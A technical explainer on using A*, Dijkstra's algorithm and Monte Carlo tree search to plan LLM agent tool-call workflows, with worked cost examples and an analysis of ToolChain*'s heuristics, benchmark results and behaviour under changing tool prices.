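# Heuristic search for planning LLM agent workflows: A* and Monte Carlo tree search

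## Workflows as graphs, and how A* and Monte Carlo tree search explore them

Heuristic search is a family of methods for finding a good sequence of steps without trying every sequence. A heuristic is an estimate of how far a partial sequence is from the goal, and the search concentrates on the sequences whose estimates look best. Three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A* (pronounced "A star") in 1968 as a way to find the shortest path through a weighted graph. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) was developed for computer Go in 2006 and later became a core part of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap. Since 2023, researchers have applied both methods to software that runs on large language models (LLMs), where the steps are requests to a model and calls to outside programs. Each step takes time and costs money,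 so trying fewer steps saves both.

### Agents, tool calls and workflows

An LLM takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop: the model picks an action, other software carries it out, the result is added to the model's input, and the model picks again. In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) formally divide each turn into internal reasoning and an external part, which is either a tool call or a final answer. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as a web search, a database query or code to execute, that the agent's software passes to the tool. The tool's response is called an observation. A model call is one request to the LLM, and it is the main unit of resource use in most of the methods that follow.

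A workflow is an executable arrangement of model calls, tool calls and checks that carries out a task. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that retrieves the relevant files, proposes edits, runs the tests and then either stops or revises. Some workflows serve a single task, while a workflow template is designed in advance and reused for many. Yue and colleagues distinguish the template from the structure that a particular run uses, and both from the trace, which is the record of what happened in that run, including retries, tool failures and costs.

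### From tools to a graph

*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form of problem that search algorithms need: a set of possible states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is a list of actions leading from the start to a goal. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) puts tool use in this form by defining the state as the problem description plus every call so far, so each new call makes the state longer. Finding the lowest-cost plan also requires a cost for each action, measured in cents, seconds or tokens (the fragments of words by which model providers measure text). The problem can then be drawn as a graph in which points are states and arrows are actions, each labelled with its cost.

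Many planners use a more compact graph, the tool graph, in which each node is a tool and a link from one tool to another means that the second can follow the first. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes ControlLLM, a system that searches such a graph for a chain of tools that fits the user's request. The links in its graph are input-output relations between tools.

These graphs can get very big. *ParaAgent* (2026) builds one over 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on which tool in a candidate pair depends on the other, and a fourth broke ties. Out of 3,366,913 judgments, the graph kept 147,503 links. About 43,000 are hard dependencies, where the later tool needs a value or state that the earlier one produces. The other 104,000 or so are soft, meaning that the order need not hold and may vary with the task. Nearly 17,000 tools have no links. This sparseness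 is useful because it leaves a planner with only a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tools. Without any links, a planner would have to consider every possible subset of tools, which *DiG-Plan* (2026) counts as 2 raised to the size of the library. Thirty tools already give more than a billion subsets, without counting the different orders in which the tools could be called.

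A shortest-path search on a list of dependencies also needs a weight for each link, such as the price of the call or the seconds it takes.

In the compact drawing, a point labeled "database query" doesn't record what the query returned or what the agent did beforehand. Li's version of the state includes this information because it keeps the whole history, but then two routes to the same tool count as two different states, and the graph unrolls into a tree. With four possible calls at each step, six steps make 4,096 different paths. The algorithms below all look for a good path in such a tree, or in the graph underneath it, while building as little of it as possible.

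### Choosing the next call and designing a template

In this area, "search" refers to two different jobs. One is choosing the next calls for a single task while it runs. Each point in this search is a partly finished task, and the search ends when the task is done, such as when a customer has an answer or a bug is fixed. The simplest agents don't search; the model reads the latest observation and picks the next tool. *GRAFT* (2026) argues that this approach depends on a strong model, needs a new model call after every observation, and makes it hard to guarantee before execution that the sequence of calls respects the dependencies among the tools. Looking several calls ahead is meant to improve on this.

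The other job is designing a template before any customer arrives. Here each point in the search is an entire workflow, and each step is an edit to it, such as adding a check or rewording a prompt. The idea predates LLM agents. In *Searching for More Efficient Dynamic Programs*, Vieira, Cotterell and Eisner (2021) searched over versions of a program, where each point was a complete working program and each step was a rewrite that kept its meaning but could change its speed. The best-known example for agent workflows is AFlow, which runs MCTS over workflow designs.

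In practice, designing a template takes more computation per candidate than searching at run time. A single task can show whether one chain of calls worked, but it shows little about a template, which has to do well on average. The designer therefore runs the whole candidate on a set of test tasks and combines the results into one score. If a candidate makes five model calls per task and the test set has 100 tasks, evaluating it takes 500 model calls. However, the design search is done once and its computation is spread over every later use, while a search at run time has to be repeated for each task. Yue and colleagues write the common aim as task quality minus a weight times execution cost, averaged over tasks. They say the main weakness of templates is that a frozen design can become brittle when the tools or incoming tasks drift away from what the designer tested.

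### Dijkstra's algorithm and A*

A small example shows how both algorithms work. A shop's assistant has to find out when a parcel will arrive. It can query the order database (2 cents) and then the carrier's tracking service (4 cents), or it can search the customer's email (3 cents) and then have a model read the shipping notice (5 cents). In the graph, S is the start, A is the state after the database query, B is the state after the email search, and G is the goal. The links, with their costs in cents, are S to A (2), A to G (4), S to B (3) and B to G (5).

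Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost path by always extending the path with the lowest cost so far. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it under the more general name uniform-cost search. The algorithm keeps a list of open points, which it has reached but not yet explored, each with its path cost g(n), the total cost of getting there.

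1. Put S on the list with a path cost of 0.
2. Take the point with the lowest path cost off the list. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise expand it: follow every link out of it, add the link's cost to g, and put the points at the other end on the list. Where a point is there already, keep the cheaper route.
4. Go back to step 2.

A* keeps all of this and changes the ordering. In place of g(n) it sorts the list by

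f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where h(n), the heuristic, estimates the cost still to pay from n to the goal. So f(n) estimates the price of a whole path that goes through n. Take h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 5, with h(G) = 0 because nothing remains to pay at the goal. The two searches then run as follows.

| Moment | Dijkstra's open list (g) | A* open list (f = g + h) |
|---|---|---|
| After expanding S | A: 2, B: 3 | A: 2 + 4 = 6, B: 3 + 5 = 8 |
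| After expanding A | B: 3, G: 6 | G: 6 + 0 = 6, B: 8 |
| Next | expands B, finds G again at 8, keeps 6 | takes G and stops |
| Then | takes G and stops | |

Both return S-A-G at a cost of 6. Dijkstra's algorithm expands B on the way and A* does not. In the second row, Dijkstra's algorithm has already reached G, but it can't stop there because it hasn't yet ruled out a 1-cent link from B to the goal. Zhu's lecture slides, *Informed Search*, give the general rule that a search may stop when it takes the goal off the list, not when the goal first appears on it. A* can ignore B because h(B) brings the estimated cost of any path through B to 8. Different prices could change both the cheapest path and the quality of the estimates, and the benchmark CostBench tests agents on such price changes.

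Saving one expansion out of three is not much, but the saving grows with the length of the path. Zhu's slides give figures for the 8-puzzle, the sliding-tile game on a three-by-three board. Uniform-cost search expands 112 points on average when the shortest solution takes 4 moves, 6,300 when it takes 8, and 3.6 million when it takes 12. For the same lengths, A* expands 13, 39 and 227 points with a crude heuristic, the number of tiles out of place. With a better one, the total distance of all tiles from their proper squares, it expands 12, 25 and 73.

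### Why a heuristic that never overestimates is enough

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). The paper's running example is a road map, where h is the airline distance to the destination. No road can be shorter than the straight line, so this h never exceeds the true remaining cost. A heuristic with that property is admissible. Setting h to 0 everywhere is also admissible, and it turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm.

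Liu and Gupta (2023) give a short proof in their course notes, *Informed Search*, that admissibility guarantees the lowest-cost path when A* searches a tree, where only one route leads to each point. Suppose the optimal path to a goal costs 6, and a finished path costing 8 is already on the open list. Some point n on the optimal path must also be on the list, because that path begins at S, and each time the search expands a point on it, the next point joins the list. The value of f(n) is at most 6, because g(n) is the cost of the optimal path as far as n, and h(n) never overestimates the cost of the rest. The finished path has an h of 0, so its f is 8. A* takes the lowest f first, so it takes n and every later point on the optimal path, including the goal, before the path at 8. The same argument works whenever the finished path costs more than the optimal one.

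If the heuristic overestimates, the argument fails at the step showing that f(n) is at most 6. In a small graph on Zhu's slides, a direct link to the goal has cost 5, and a detour through a middle point has cost 1 + 3 = 4. The heuristic estimates the remaining cost from the middle point as 6, when it is 3. The detour gets f = 1 + 6 = 7 and the direct link gets f = 5, so A* returns the direct link even though the detour has a lower cost.

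To save work, A* programs often expand each point at most once, and admissibility alone then no longer guarantees a lowest-cost path. The heuristic must also be consistent, which means that h never falls along a link by more than the link's cost. Liu and Gupta show a five-point graph with an admissible but inconsistent heuristic where A* finds a path costing 6 although one costing 5 exists. The search reaches a shared point by the higher-cost route first, then skips that point when it arrives by the lower-cost route. The 1968 version of A* avoids this error by reopening a point whenever it finds a lower-cost route to it.

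Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also require every link to cost at least some fixed amount above zero, and their proof that the search terminates depends on this. If some tools are free and the state is the whole history of calls, the search could keep adding free calls forever without increasing g. Giving every call a small positive cost, even if only for the time it takes, removes the problem.

### Where A* fits

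A* seems best suited to tasks with a clear goal, additive costs and a good estimate of the distance left, and the parcel example has all three to an unusual degree. The search can recognize G by checking whether the assistant has a delivery date. A task like "Write a persuasive summary" has no such test, so it is unclear what h would measure the distance to.

A* also assumes that a path's cost is the sum of the costs of its links, as the 1968 paper defines it, and g(n) means little otherwise. Tool prices mostly add this way. Model calls fit less well, because an agent that reads a long document early will usually carry that text into each later call and pay for it again. The price of a link then depends on the route that led to it. Including the history in the state makes the costs additive again, but it also turns the graph back into a fast-growing tree.

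In the example, the estimate h equals the true remaining cost at both A and B, but nobody planning real tool calls should expect that. The usual method, in both sets of course materials, is to solve an easier version of the problem with some of its rules removed, as airline distance does by ignoring the roads. If every way of finishing needs at least two more calls and no tool costs less than 1 cent, a planner can set h = 2. This never overestimates while those prices hold, but it is weak, and a weak h leaves A* doing nearly as much work as Dijkstra's algorithm. Stronger estimates tend to take more computation at each point, a trade-off that Liu and Gupta point out for puzzles. The trade-off is worse for agent workflows when the estimate comes from a language model, because each h then takes a model call. The model's answer isn't guaranteed to be admissible either.

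### Monte Carlo tree search

For some problems, nobody can write a useful heuristic h in advance. Vieira and colleagues found it hard to derive one for their program rewrites, because the valuable rewrites first make the program worse and improve it only several steps later. They used MCTS as one of their search methods. MCTS needs no hand-made heuristic, because it looks ahead by playing plans out and recording their scores. It also needs no cost on each link, only a score for a plan's final result.

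MCTS starts with a tree containing only the initial state, then cycles through four phases until the budget runs out.

1. Selection: move down the tree from the start, choosing a branch at each point by a fixed rule, until reaching a point that still has untried continuations.
2. Expansion: add one or more of those continuations to the tree. With an LLM this usually means asking the model to propose next steps.
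3. Simulation: play the partial plan through to its end to see how it turns out. This is a rollout, and its steps need not join the tree.
4. Backup: score the outcome and add the score to the record of every point on the way back up to the start.

The rule in the selection phase is usually UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At a state s it picks the action a with the highest value of

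Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average score of the rounds that took action a from s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and c is a constant the designer sets. The square-root term is a bonus for branches the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search visits a branch and grows slowly as the search visits the others.

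Suppose a state has had ten visits, seven to a web search that averages 0.6 and three to a database query that averages 0.5. With c = 1, the web search scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and the database query scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38, so the next round goes to the database query despite its lower average. With c = 0.2, the scores are 0.71 and 0.68, so the next round goes to the web search. The best c has to be found by experiment. *LLM-First Search* (2025) tested a close relative of UCT and found that 0.5 and 1.0 worked about equally well on Countdown, an arithmetic game, while 0.5 did better on small sudoku puzzles.

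Vieira and colleagues note that MCTS converges on the best sequence given enough rounds and a suitable c. They ran 300,000 rounds on their harder tests, which was practical because scoring a candidate took little more than reading through the program and counting variables. Even so, beam search, a simpler method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each level, did slightly better overall. LLM agents typically use 20 to 50 rollouts, according to the practitioner's guide in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The convergence guarantee offers little assurance with so few rollouts, and much depends on the quality of the model's proposals and the scores. The same survey finds tree search most effective where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and code with unit tests, and reports that gains of 10 to 40% over the model's single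 most likely answer are routine there.

Unlike simulated moves in Go, tool calls cannot always be undone. Li's table of task types lists actions in tool-based tasks as only "maybe" reversible, and a rollout that actually sends an email or places an order cannot take it back. A designer therefore has to limit rollouts to harmless calls, run them in a copy of the environment, or have a model predict what each tool would return. The last option requires even more model calls.

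### Counting the model calls

Li sorts a language model's work in a search into three roles: proposing actions, scoring states and predicting the next state. Each use of a role usually takes at least one model call, so it is easy to estimate roughly how many calls a search needs. The figures here are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

In each iteration, MCTS makes one call to expand a state, six to play the plan out over six further steps, and one to score the result. Over 30 iterations, which is within the usual range for agents, these 8 calls add up to 240. The best-first search tested in *LLM-First Search* keeps states in a queue sorted by a model's estimate of their value and always expands the best one. With one call to expand and one to score all the new states together, it makes 60 calls in 30 iterations. If each expansion produces four children and the model scores them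 one at a time, it makes 5 calls per iteration and 150 in total.

| Method, 30 iterations | Calls per iteration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS with six-step rollouts | 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 | 240 |
| Best-first, children scored together | 1 + 1 = 2 | 60 |
| Best-first, four children scored separately | 1 + 4 = 5 | 150 |

Rollouts account for 180 of the 240 MCTS calls. If a model or a trained scorer evaluates each new state directly instead, MCTS needs 60 calls, the same as best-first search when it scores all children in one call. Best-first search loses its advantage over MCTS with rollouts if it scores seven children separately, because it then also needs 8 calls per iteration. The number of calls depends more on rollout length and on how many states share a scoring call than on the choice of algorithm.

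The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of cost and running time. Later calls in a rollout carry a longer history and so use more tokens, and calls that run in parallel add to the cost but add little to the running time. Experiments with ToolChain*, an A* planner for tool calls, measured running time directly. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that MCTS often generates dozens of times more tokens than simpler methods such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. Much of that text is generated only to estimate the value of a branch and never becomes part of an answer.

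By contrast, A* over a stored tool graph makes no model calls during the search, however many nodes it expands, if the links and their weights are already in a table and h comes from a formula. Building that table can still take many model judgments. *ParaAgent* used about 3.4 million of them to find the dependencies among its 50,011 tools, without assigning any weights.

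## ToolChain*: A* search over tool calls

A planner can run A* without a stored tool graph if the LLM proposes the links during the search. *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2023) presents an early planner of this kind, ToolChain*. Given a request such as a house search, it grows a tree of possible function calls and returns one chain of calls to execute. It is meant to avoid the problems of single-path agents, which carry an early mistake into every later step, and of MCTS planners, which need a rollout in every round. A* avoids the rollouts, but ToolChain* has no price list or map from which to estimate the remaining cost. It derives both g and h from a memory of successful plans and from the LLM's own guesses.

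### The search loop

Each node in the tree is one function call with its arguments. The state at a node is the user's request plus the calls chosen on the path to that node. It contains no tool results, because in this formulation the tools run only after the plan is complete. The search starts from the request alone and repeats three phases.

1. Selection: take the node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n) among those the search has not yet expanded.
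2. Expansion: give the LLM the function documentation, a few worked examples, the request and the calls so far, and sample ten candidates for the next call. Identical candidates merge, so each distinct call becomes one child.
3. Update: compute g and h for the children and add them to the list of nodes waiting for expansion.

The default limit is ten steps. Unlike MCTS, ToolChain* does not pass scores back up the tree. It abandons a bad branch when the branch's accumulated cost leaves another node with a lower f.

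### The two cost functions

Both functions start from scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and subtract them from 1 to turn them into costs. For the path already taken,

g(n) = Σ (1 − O(i))^α · (1 − V(i))^(1−α)

where the sum runs over every call i on the path to n, including n itself.

- O(i) is the overlap with memory. ToolChain* takes the plan up to call i and finds the longest common subsequence it shares with each remembered plan, meaning the longest list of calls that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that list by the length of the shorter plan and keeps the best score.
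- V(i) is the share of the ten samples in which the LLM proposed call i.

The memory starts with the dataset's example plans and grows as ToolChain* solves more tasks. With the default α = 0.5, the cost of a step is the square root of the product of the two factors.

The estimate of the remaining cost has the same shape:

h(n) = (1 − P(n))^β · (1 − D(n))^(1−β)

P(n) is the call's average position in the remembered plans that contain it, as a fraction of plan length, so a call that always comes fourth out of five has P = 0.8. The printed formula sums these positions, but the accompanying text describes an average, which must be the right reading because a sum could exceed 1 and put a negative number under the square root. If no remembered plan contains the call, ToolChain* uses the remembered call with the most similar text.

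The LLM writes out a complete plan that passes through n, and D(n) is the number of calls so far divided by the length of that plan. Zhuang and colleagues preferred this to asking the model how close it was to finishing, because such self-ratings tend to be overconfident. The default β is also 0.5.

A plan's "cost" is low when the plan resembles past successes and the model repeatedly proposes its steps. It measures unfamiliarity more than expense, since neither formula includes price, running time or token count.

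### One node with numbers

Home Search, one of the test environments, has functions for setting up a property search. Suppose the memory holds two plans. One has six calls: `set_location`, `set_buy_or_rent`, `select_home_type`, `set_num_beds`, `set_max_price` and `search`. The other has four: `set_location`, `set_buy_or_rent`, `set_max_price` and `search`. A customer wants to buy a townhouse within 40 minutes of work. The search has already chosen `set_location` and `set_buy_or_rent`. Both match the memory perfectly, so their cost is 0. Of the ten samples for the third call, four are `set_max_commute_time` and six are `select_home_type`. For both candidates, the LLM's imagined plan has six calls.

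| | `set_max_commute_time` | `select_home_type` |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap O | 2/3 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Vote share V | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| g | √(0.33 × 0.6) = 0.45 | √(0 × 0.4) = 0 |
| Usual position P | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Imagined plan done D | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| h | √(0.21 × 0.5) = 0.32 | √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 |
| f = g + h | 0.77 | 0.5 |

No plan in memory contains `set_max_commute_time`, so ToolChain* takes its position from the call with the most similar name, `set_max_price`, which is fifth of six in one plan and third of four in the other. A* expands `select_home_type` first. The customer needs both calls, but the commute limit adds cost wherever it appears in the plan, only because no earlier customer asked for one.

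Because the two factors are multiplied, a step that matches memory perfectly has a cost of 0, however rarely the LLM proposes it. A short plan can therefore have a cost of 0 even if it leaves out part of the request. The chain `set_location`, `set_buy_or_rent`, `search` does so because it appears in order in both remembered plans, although it ignores the townhouse and the commute. Only the LLM's proposals and its imagined plan can prevent the search from ending there.

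### Success rates

Zhuang and colleagues tested ToolChain* on four environments from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks: Home Search (15 functions, 100 tasks), Trip Booking (20 functions, 120 tasks), Google Sheets (108 functions, 70 tasks), and Virtual Home, a simulated household (40 functions, 100 tasks). The comparison methods included ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning with single tool calls; AdaPlanner, which rewrites its whole plan after feedback; and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and has the LLM rate them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The single-environment columns are for GPT-3.5.

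| Method | Home Search | Trip Booking | Google Sheets | Virtual Home | Average, GPT-3.5 | Average, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no search | 80.0 | 85.8 | 51.4 | 18.9 | 59.2 | 70.0 |
| ReAct | 83.0 | 86.7 | 47.1 | 20.5 | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| AdaPlanner | 90.0 | 87.5 | 55.7 | 20.7 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts (breadth-first) | 83.0 | 83.3 | 48.6 | 21.8 | 59.9 | 69.3 |
| MCTS | 85.0 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 24.4 | 64.8 | 72.1 |
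| ToolChain* | 93.0 | 90.8 | 61.4 | 28.6 | 68.5 | 74.7 |

On the 70 Google Sheets tasks, MCTS solved 62.9% with GPT-3.5 and ToolChain* solved 61.4%, a difference of one task. With GPT-4, ToolChain* led by 68.6% to 66.7%. In the two booking environments, a single GPT-4 prompt already solved about 97% of the tasks, which left little room for any search method to improve. ToolChain*'s gains with GPT-4 came mostly from Virtual Home, where it solved 34.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for a single prompt. It is hard to predict how large the gains would be with current models, since the experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

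Results also depend on the feedback each environment gives. Home Search and Trip Booking return precise error messages, such as the name of a function that does not exist, and AdaPlanner beat the older tree searches there. Those searches did better in the two environments with the largest sets of functions. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, ToolChain* added only 0.8 points to an existing tool-using system. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the rigid order in which those questions require tools, which leaves few alternative orderings to search.

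*ToolChain* also reports results on grade-school mathematics, where it computed g and h from only the LLM's vote share and imagined plan because it had no memory of plans. On 100 hard problems, GPT-3.5 solved 52% with ToolChain*, 47% by sampling many answers and taking the majority, and 27% with MCTS. On the full set of 1,319 problems, ToolChain* led majority voting by less than a percentage point, 77.0% to 76.1%.

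A test by outside researchers was less favorable. *Tool-Planner* (2024) groups tools with similar functions so that an agent can swap one for another when a call fails. It compares this method with ToolChain* on a different benchmark, also called ToolBench, that has 16,464 real functions. The measure is win rate, or how often an evaluator prefers a method's solution to a reference solution. With GPT-3.5, ToolChain* trailed a depth-first search on all six parts of the benchmark, by 1.3 to 6.5 points. With GPT-4, it led on two parts and trailed on four. On one of those four it scored 38.5% against 65.8% for the depth-first search, but most of the other gaps were only a few points. *Tool-Planner* concludes that ToolChain* suits sets of 10 to 100 tools and degrades badly beyond that, though apart from the one outlier, the reported results show a milder decline.

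### Running time and the number of model calls

In the abstract, Zhuang and colleagues report that ToolChain* takes 7.35 times less time than the baselines on tool use and 2.31 times less on mathematics, without naming those baselines. In the body of the paper, with GPT-3.5, ToolChain* is 37.2% faster than breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, the fastest of the other tree searches, and 415.84% faster than MCTS. If 415.84% is a difference in speed, MCTS took about 5.2 times as long as ToolChain*, which is still short of the abstract's 7.35. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that ToolChain* is slower than writing a single plan and executing it.

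The ToolChain* paper attributes its saving over MCTS to expansion taking a single LLM call instead of a rollout. That is true only of proposing the next step, and only if one request returns all ten samples, which the model still has to generate. Each distinct child then needs an imagined plan to compute its h. If the ten samples contain three distinct calls, one expansion takes 13 generated texts, and four requests if each imagined plan is requested separately.

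An imagined plan also resembles a rollout, since in both the model plays the task through to the end to judge the current node. ToolChain* writes the whole continuation in one call and uses only its length, whereas the MCTS baseline simulates it step by step. Making fewer calls probably accounts for much of the saved time, but the model still has to generate the tokens for the continuation. The paper's efficiency tests measure seconds, not tokens or money, so they don't show how much cheaper ToolChain* is to run.

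### How much the heuristic adds

Zhuang and colleagues removed each part of the cost functions in turn and ran GPT-3.5 on ToolBench again.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full ToolChain* | 68.5% |
| Without P (usual position in past plans) | 65.0% |
| Without D (imagined plan) | 61.8% |
| Without h | 62.3% |
| Without O (overlap with past plans) | 65.5% |
| Without V (vote share) | 61.7% |
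| Without g | 40.3% |

Removing the heuristic h lowers performance by 6.2 points. The search still beats ReAct by 3 points but falls below MCTS, so the lead over MCTS depends on h. Removing g lowers performance much more. A search guided by h alone solves far fewer tasks than a single prompt with no search, because it greedily favors short plans and ignores mistakes already made.

Within h, the usual position P does not help on its own. The version that keeps P and drops the imagined plan scores 61.8%, slightly below the version with no heuristic. Keeping only the imagined plan gives 65.0%. P seems to help only in combination with D, and removing it changed nothing on Google Sheets. The memory was more useful on Virtual Home, where the example plans supplied at the start were good. Removing O there lowered the score by 6 points, compared with 3.3 points for removing V.

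These gains in success rate mean that the heuristic changes which plan ToolChain* returns. In textbook A*, an admissible h, one that never overestimates the remaining cost, reduces the number of expansions but does not change the cost of the returned plan. One reason for the difference may be the step limit, which can stop a slow search before it reaches a good plan. Another is that the lowest-cost plan is not always correct, so h also provides information about plan quality. The ablation does not report running times, so it does not show how much work h saves.

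### Why the A* guarantee does not carry over

ToolChain* can miss the lowest-cost plan, although Zhuang and colleagues describe it as finding globally optimal solutions. In the worked example, after `select_home_type`, the LLM could finish with the last three calls of the six-call plan. Each costs 0, so the true remaining cost is 0, while h is 0.5. Suppose another branch has already reached a finished plan with a total cost of 0.4. Its imagined plan is complete, so D = 1, h = 0 and f = 0.4. A* selects the finished plan first and returns it, even though a plan with a total cost of 0 was available.

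Since h never exceeds 1, it can overestimate by at most 1, and the standard proof then shows that the returned plan costs at most 1 more than the cheapest plan in the tree. This bound is weak, because an entire plan can cost less than 1. Replacing h with a safer formula would be hard, because the remaining steps may all have zero cost, so only 0 is certain never to overestimate. A positive minimum cost per call would solve this problem and also meet the condition that the 1968 proof requires for termination. ToolChain* instead relies on its step limit to stop the search.

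Even with a perfect h, A* could search only the calls that the LLM sampled. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that expanding the same state twice with an LLM can yield different successors, and that a pruned branch cannot be recovered. A* therefore finds the lowest-cost path through a random sample of the tree. Sharon compared implementations that search over model-written steps and found none that computed its heuristic from an explicit model of the domain. Sharon also lists ToolChain* and Q*, a 2024 method whose h comes from a trained value model, as cases of A* without an admissibility guarantee. Li raises the same problem for any h that depends on LLM-generated states.

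ToolChain* solved more tasks than the methods it was tested against, despite lacking a guarantee of optimality. The results support calling it a good best-first search but not calling its plans optimal, and "lowest cost" here means most familiar in any case.

### A*-type planners since 2023

Later systems have kept the form f = g + h but changed how they compute g and h. *R2D2* (Huang, Basu and colleagues, 2025), a system for web agents, turns pages from earlier attempts into a graph, with pages as nodes and actions such as clicks as links. An LLM estimates how likely the pages beyond each node are to hold the answer. The search runs over this stored graph rather than the live site, and the LLM then ranks the paths found. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, R2D2 solved 27.3% of tasks in 13.1 steps on average. An earlier best-first tree search solved about 19% in 33.8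 steps.

It is doubtful that A* explains much of this result. R2D2 searches until it has evaluated every reachable page, so the heuristic changes the order of visits but not their number. The published pseudocode also adds each page's h to the parent's f, which accumulates estimates along the path, whereas A* adds a single estimate to the path cost. The map of visited pages and the stored lessons from failed attempts probably contribute more. When the agent could learn only from successful attempts, the success rate fell to 20.5%. The step count also excludes the exploration that built the memory.

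In route planning, *LLM-A\** (2024) adds a term from a language model to the usual straight-line distance, so that the search prefers paths through places the model suggests. The extra term can push the estimate above the true cost, so the paper's appendix recommends an ordinary admissible heuristic where the best path is essential. *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026) similarly adds the estimated distance to the next of several waypoints chosen by the model, so its heuristic may also be inadmissible.

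*SCPRM* (2026) applies the idea to answering questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It replaces costs with rewards and looks for the highest F(n) = G(n) + H(n), where G is the reward collected so far and H is the expected remaining reward. To guarantee an optimal path, H must never *underestimate* the remaining reward, whereas in ordinary A* it must never overestimate the remaining cost. A long path can also collect more reward than a short one simply by having more steps, while in ordinary A* extra steps never lower a path's cost.

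*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses computed costs. Each tool has a list of variables it needs and a list it produces, and a planner looks for the shortest sequence of tools that produces everything the goal requires. The LLM then sees only the tools needed for the next step. In the main experiments every tool costs 1, though the formula can also include prices and a risk penalty. With unit costs, h = 1 is a simple admissible heuristic while the goal still lacks a variable, because at least one more call is necessary. Unlike ToolChain*, this method requires someone to describe every tool's inputs and outputs correctly beforehand.

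### When the tools differ from the remembered ones

ToolChain*'s formulas suggest that it can assign a lower cost to an old tool than to a better new one, though Zhuang and colleagues did not test this. Suppose every remembered plan for a request uses the same five calls, and the company then adds two new tools that do the whole job in two calls. The LLM reads the new documentation and proposes the first new tool in eight of its ten samples. No remembered plan contains that tool, so O = 0 and the step has a cost of √(1 × 0.2) = 0.45. The first call of the old chain has a cost of 0 because it matches memory perfectly, even though the LLM proposed it only twice.

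The outcome now depends on the new tool's name. The tool has no usual position in a plan, so ToolChain* uses the position of the remembered call with the most similar name. If that call usually comes a quarter of the way through a plan, h is √(0.75 × 0.5) = 0.61 and f is 1.06. The old chain starts at f = 0.8, and f drops by 0.2 with each call until it reaches 0, so the search follows the five old calls to the end and never tries the shorter route. If the position were 0.9 instead, h would be 0.22 and f would be 0.67, and A* would expand the new tool first, even though the tool does the same thing in both cases.

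Removing a tool should do less harm, because the LLM is unlikely to propose a function missing from its documentation. Tools that still work but are no longer the best choice pose a greater risk. The memory stores each successful plan, so every success with one of these tools adds another plan that favors it.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that ToolChain*'s memory-based scores helped less than its other scores because they work poorly on new actions and tasks. *ToolLIFT* (2026) tests a possible remedy by recording past plans as sequences of functions rather than of specific tools, so that experience with one tool can inform the use of another that does the same job. On tools with little recorded use, it did better than a variant that kept records for individual tools. It also beat the strongest competing method by 3.2 to 4.9 points in accuracy on three sets of tools that were new to it.

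ToolChain* would not respond to a change in price alone. If the fourth call of the old chain became ten times as expensive, O, V, P and D would all stay the same unless the price appeared in the documentation and changed the LLM's proposals.

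## CostBench: planning when tool prices and tools change

Unlike ToolChain*, a planner that adds up real prices can respond when a price changes, but its plan, price table and heuristic can each go out of date. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a set of travel-planning tasks with priced tools, measures how well LLM agents adapt to such changes when planning without a search algorithm. The parcel example from the first section shows what goes wrong for an agent that plans with one.

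### Two price changes in the parcel example

At the original prices, the database and tracking route (S-A-G) costs 2 + 4 = 6 cents and the email route (S-B-G) costs 3 + 5 = 8 cents. The heuristic values are h(A) = 4 and h(B) = 5.

Suppose the carrier raises the price of tracking from 4 cents to 9. The old heuristic is still admissible, because the true remaining cost from A has risen while h(A) is still 4. A new A* search expands S and A and reaches the goal by the old plan, which now costs 11 cents. B is still on the open list with f = 8, so the search expands B, finds the goal again at 8 cents and stops. It returns the best path after three expansions instead of two.

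Now suppose tracking stays at 4 cents and reading the notice falls from 5 cents to 1. The cheapest path is S-B-G at 4 cents, but h(B) is still 5, which is now an overestimate, so f(B) is still 3 + 5 = 8. A* expands A, reaches the goal at 6 cents and stops without expanding B.

| | Tracking rises from 4 to 9 | Reading the notice falls from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best path at the new prices | S-B-G, 8 cents | S-B-G, 4 cents |
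| Keep the old plan | S-A-G, 11 cents | S-A-G, 6 cents |
| Search again with the old price table | S-A-G, 11 cents | S-A-G, 6 cents |
| A* with new prices and the old h | S-B-G, 8 cents | S-A-G, 6 cents |
| Dijkstra's algorithm with new prices | S-B-G, 8 cents | S-B-G, 4 cents |

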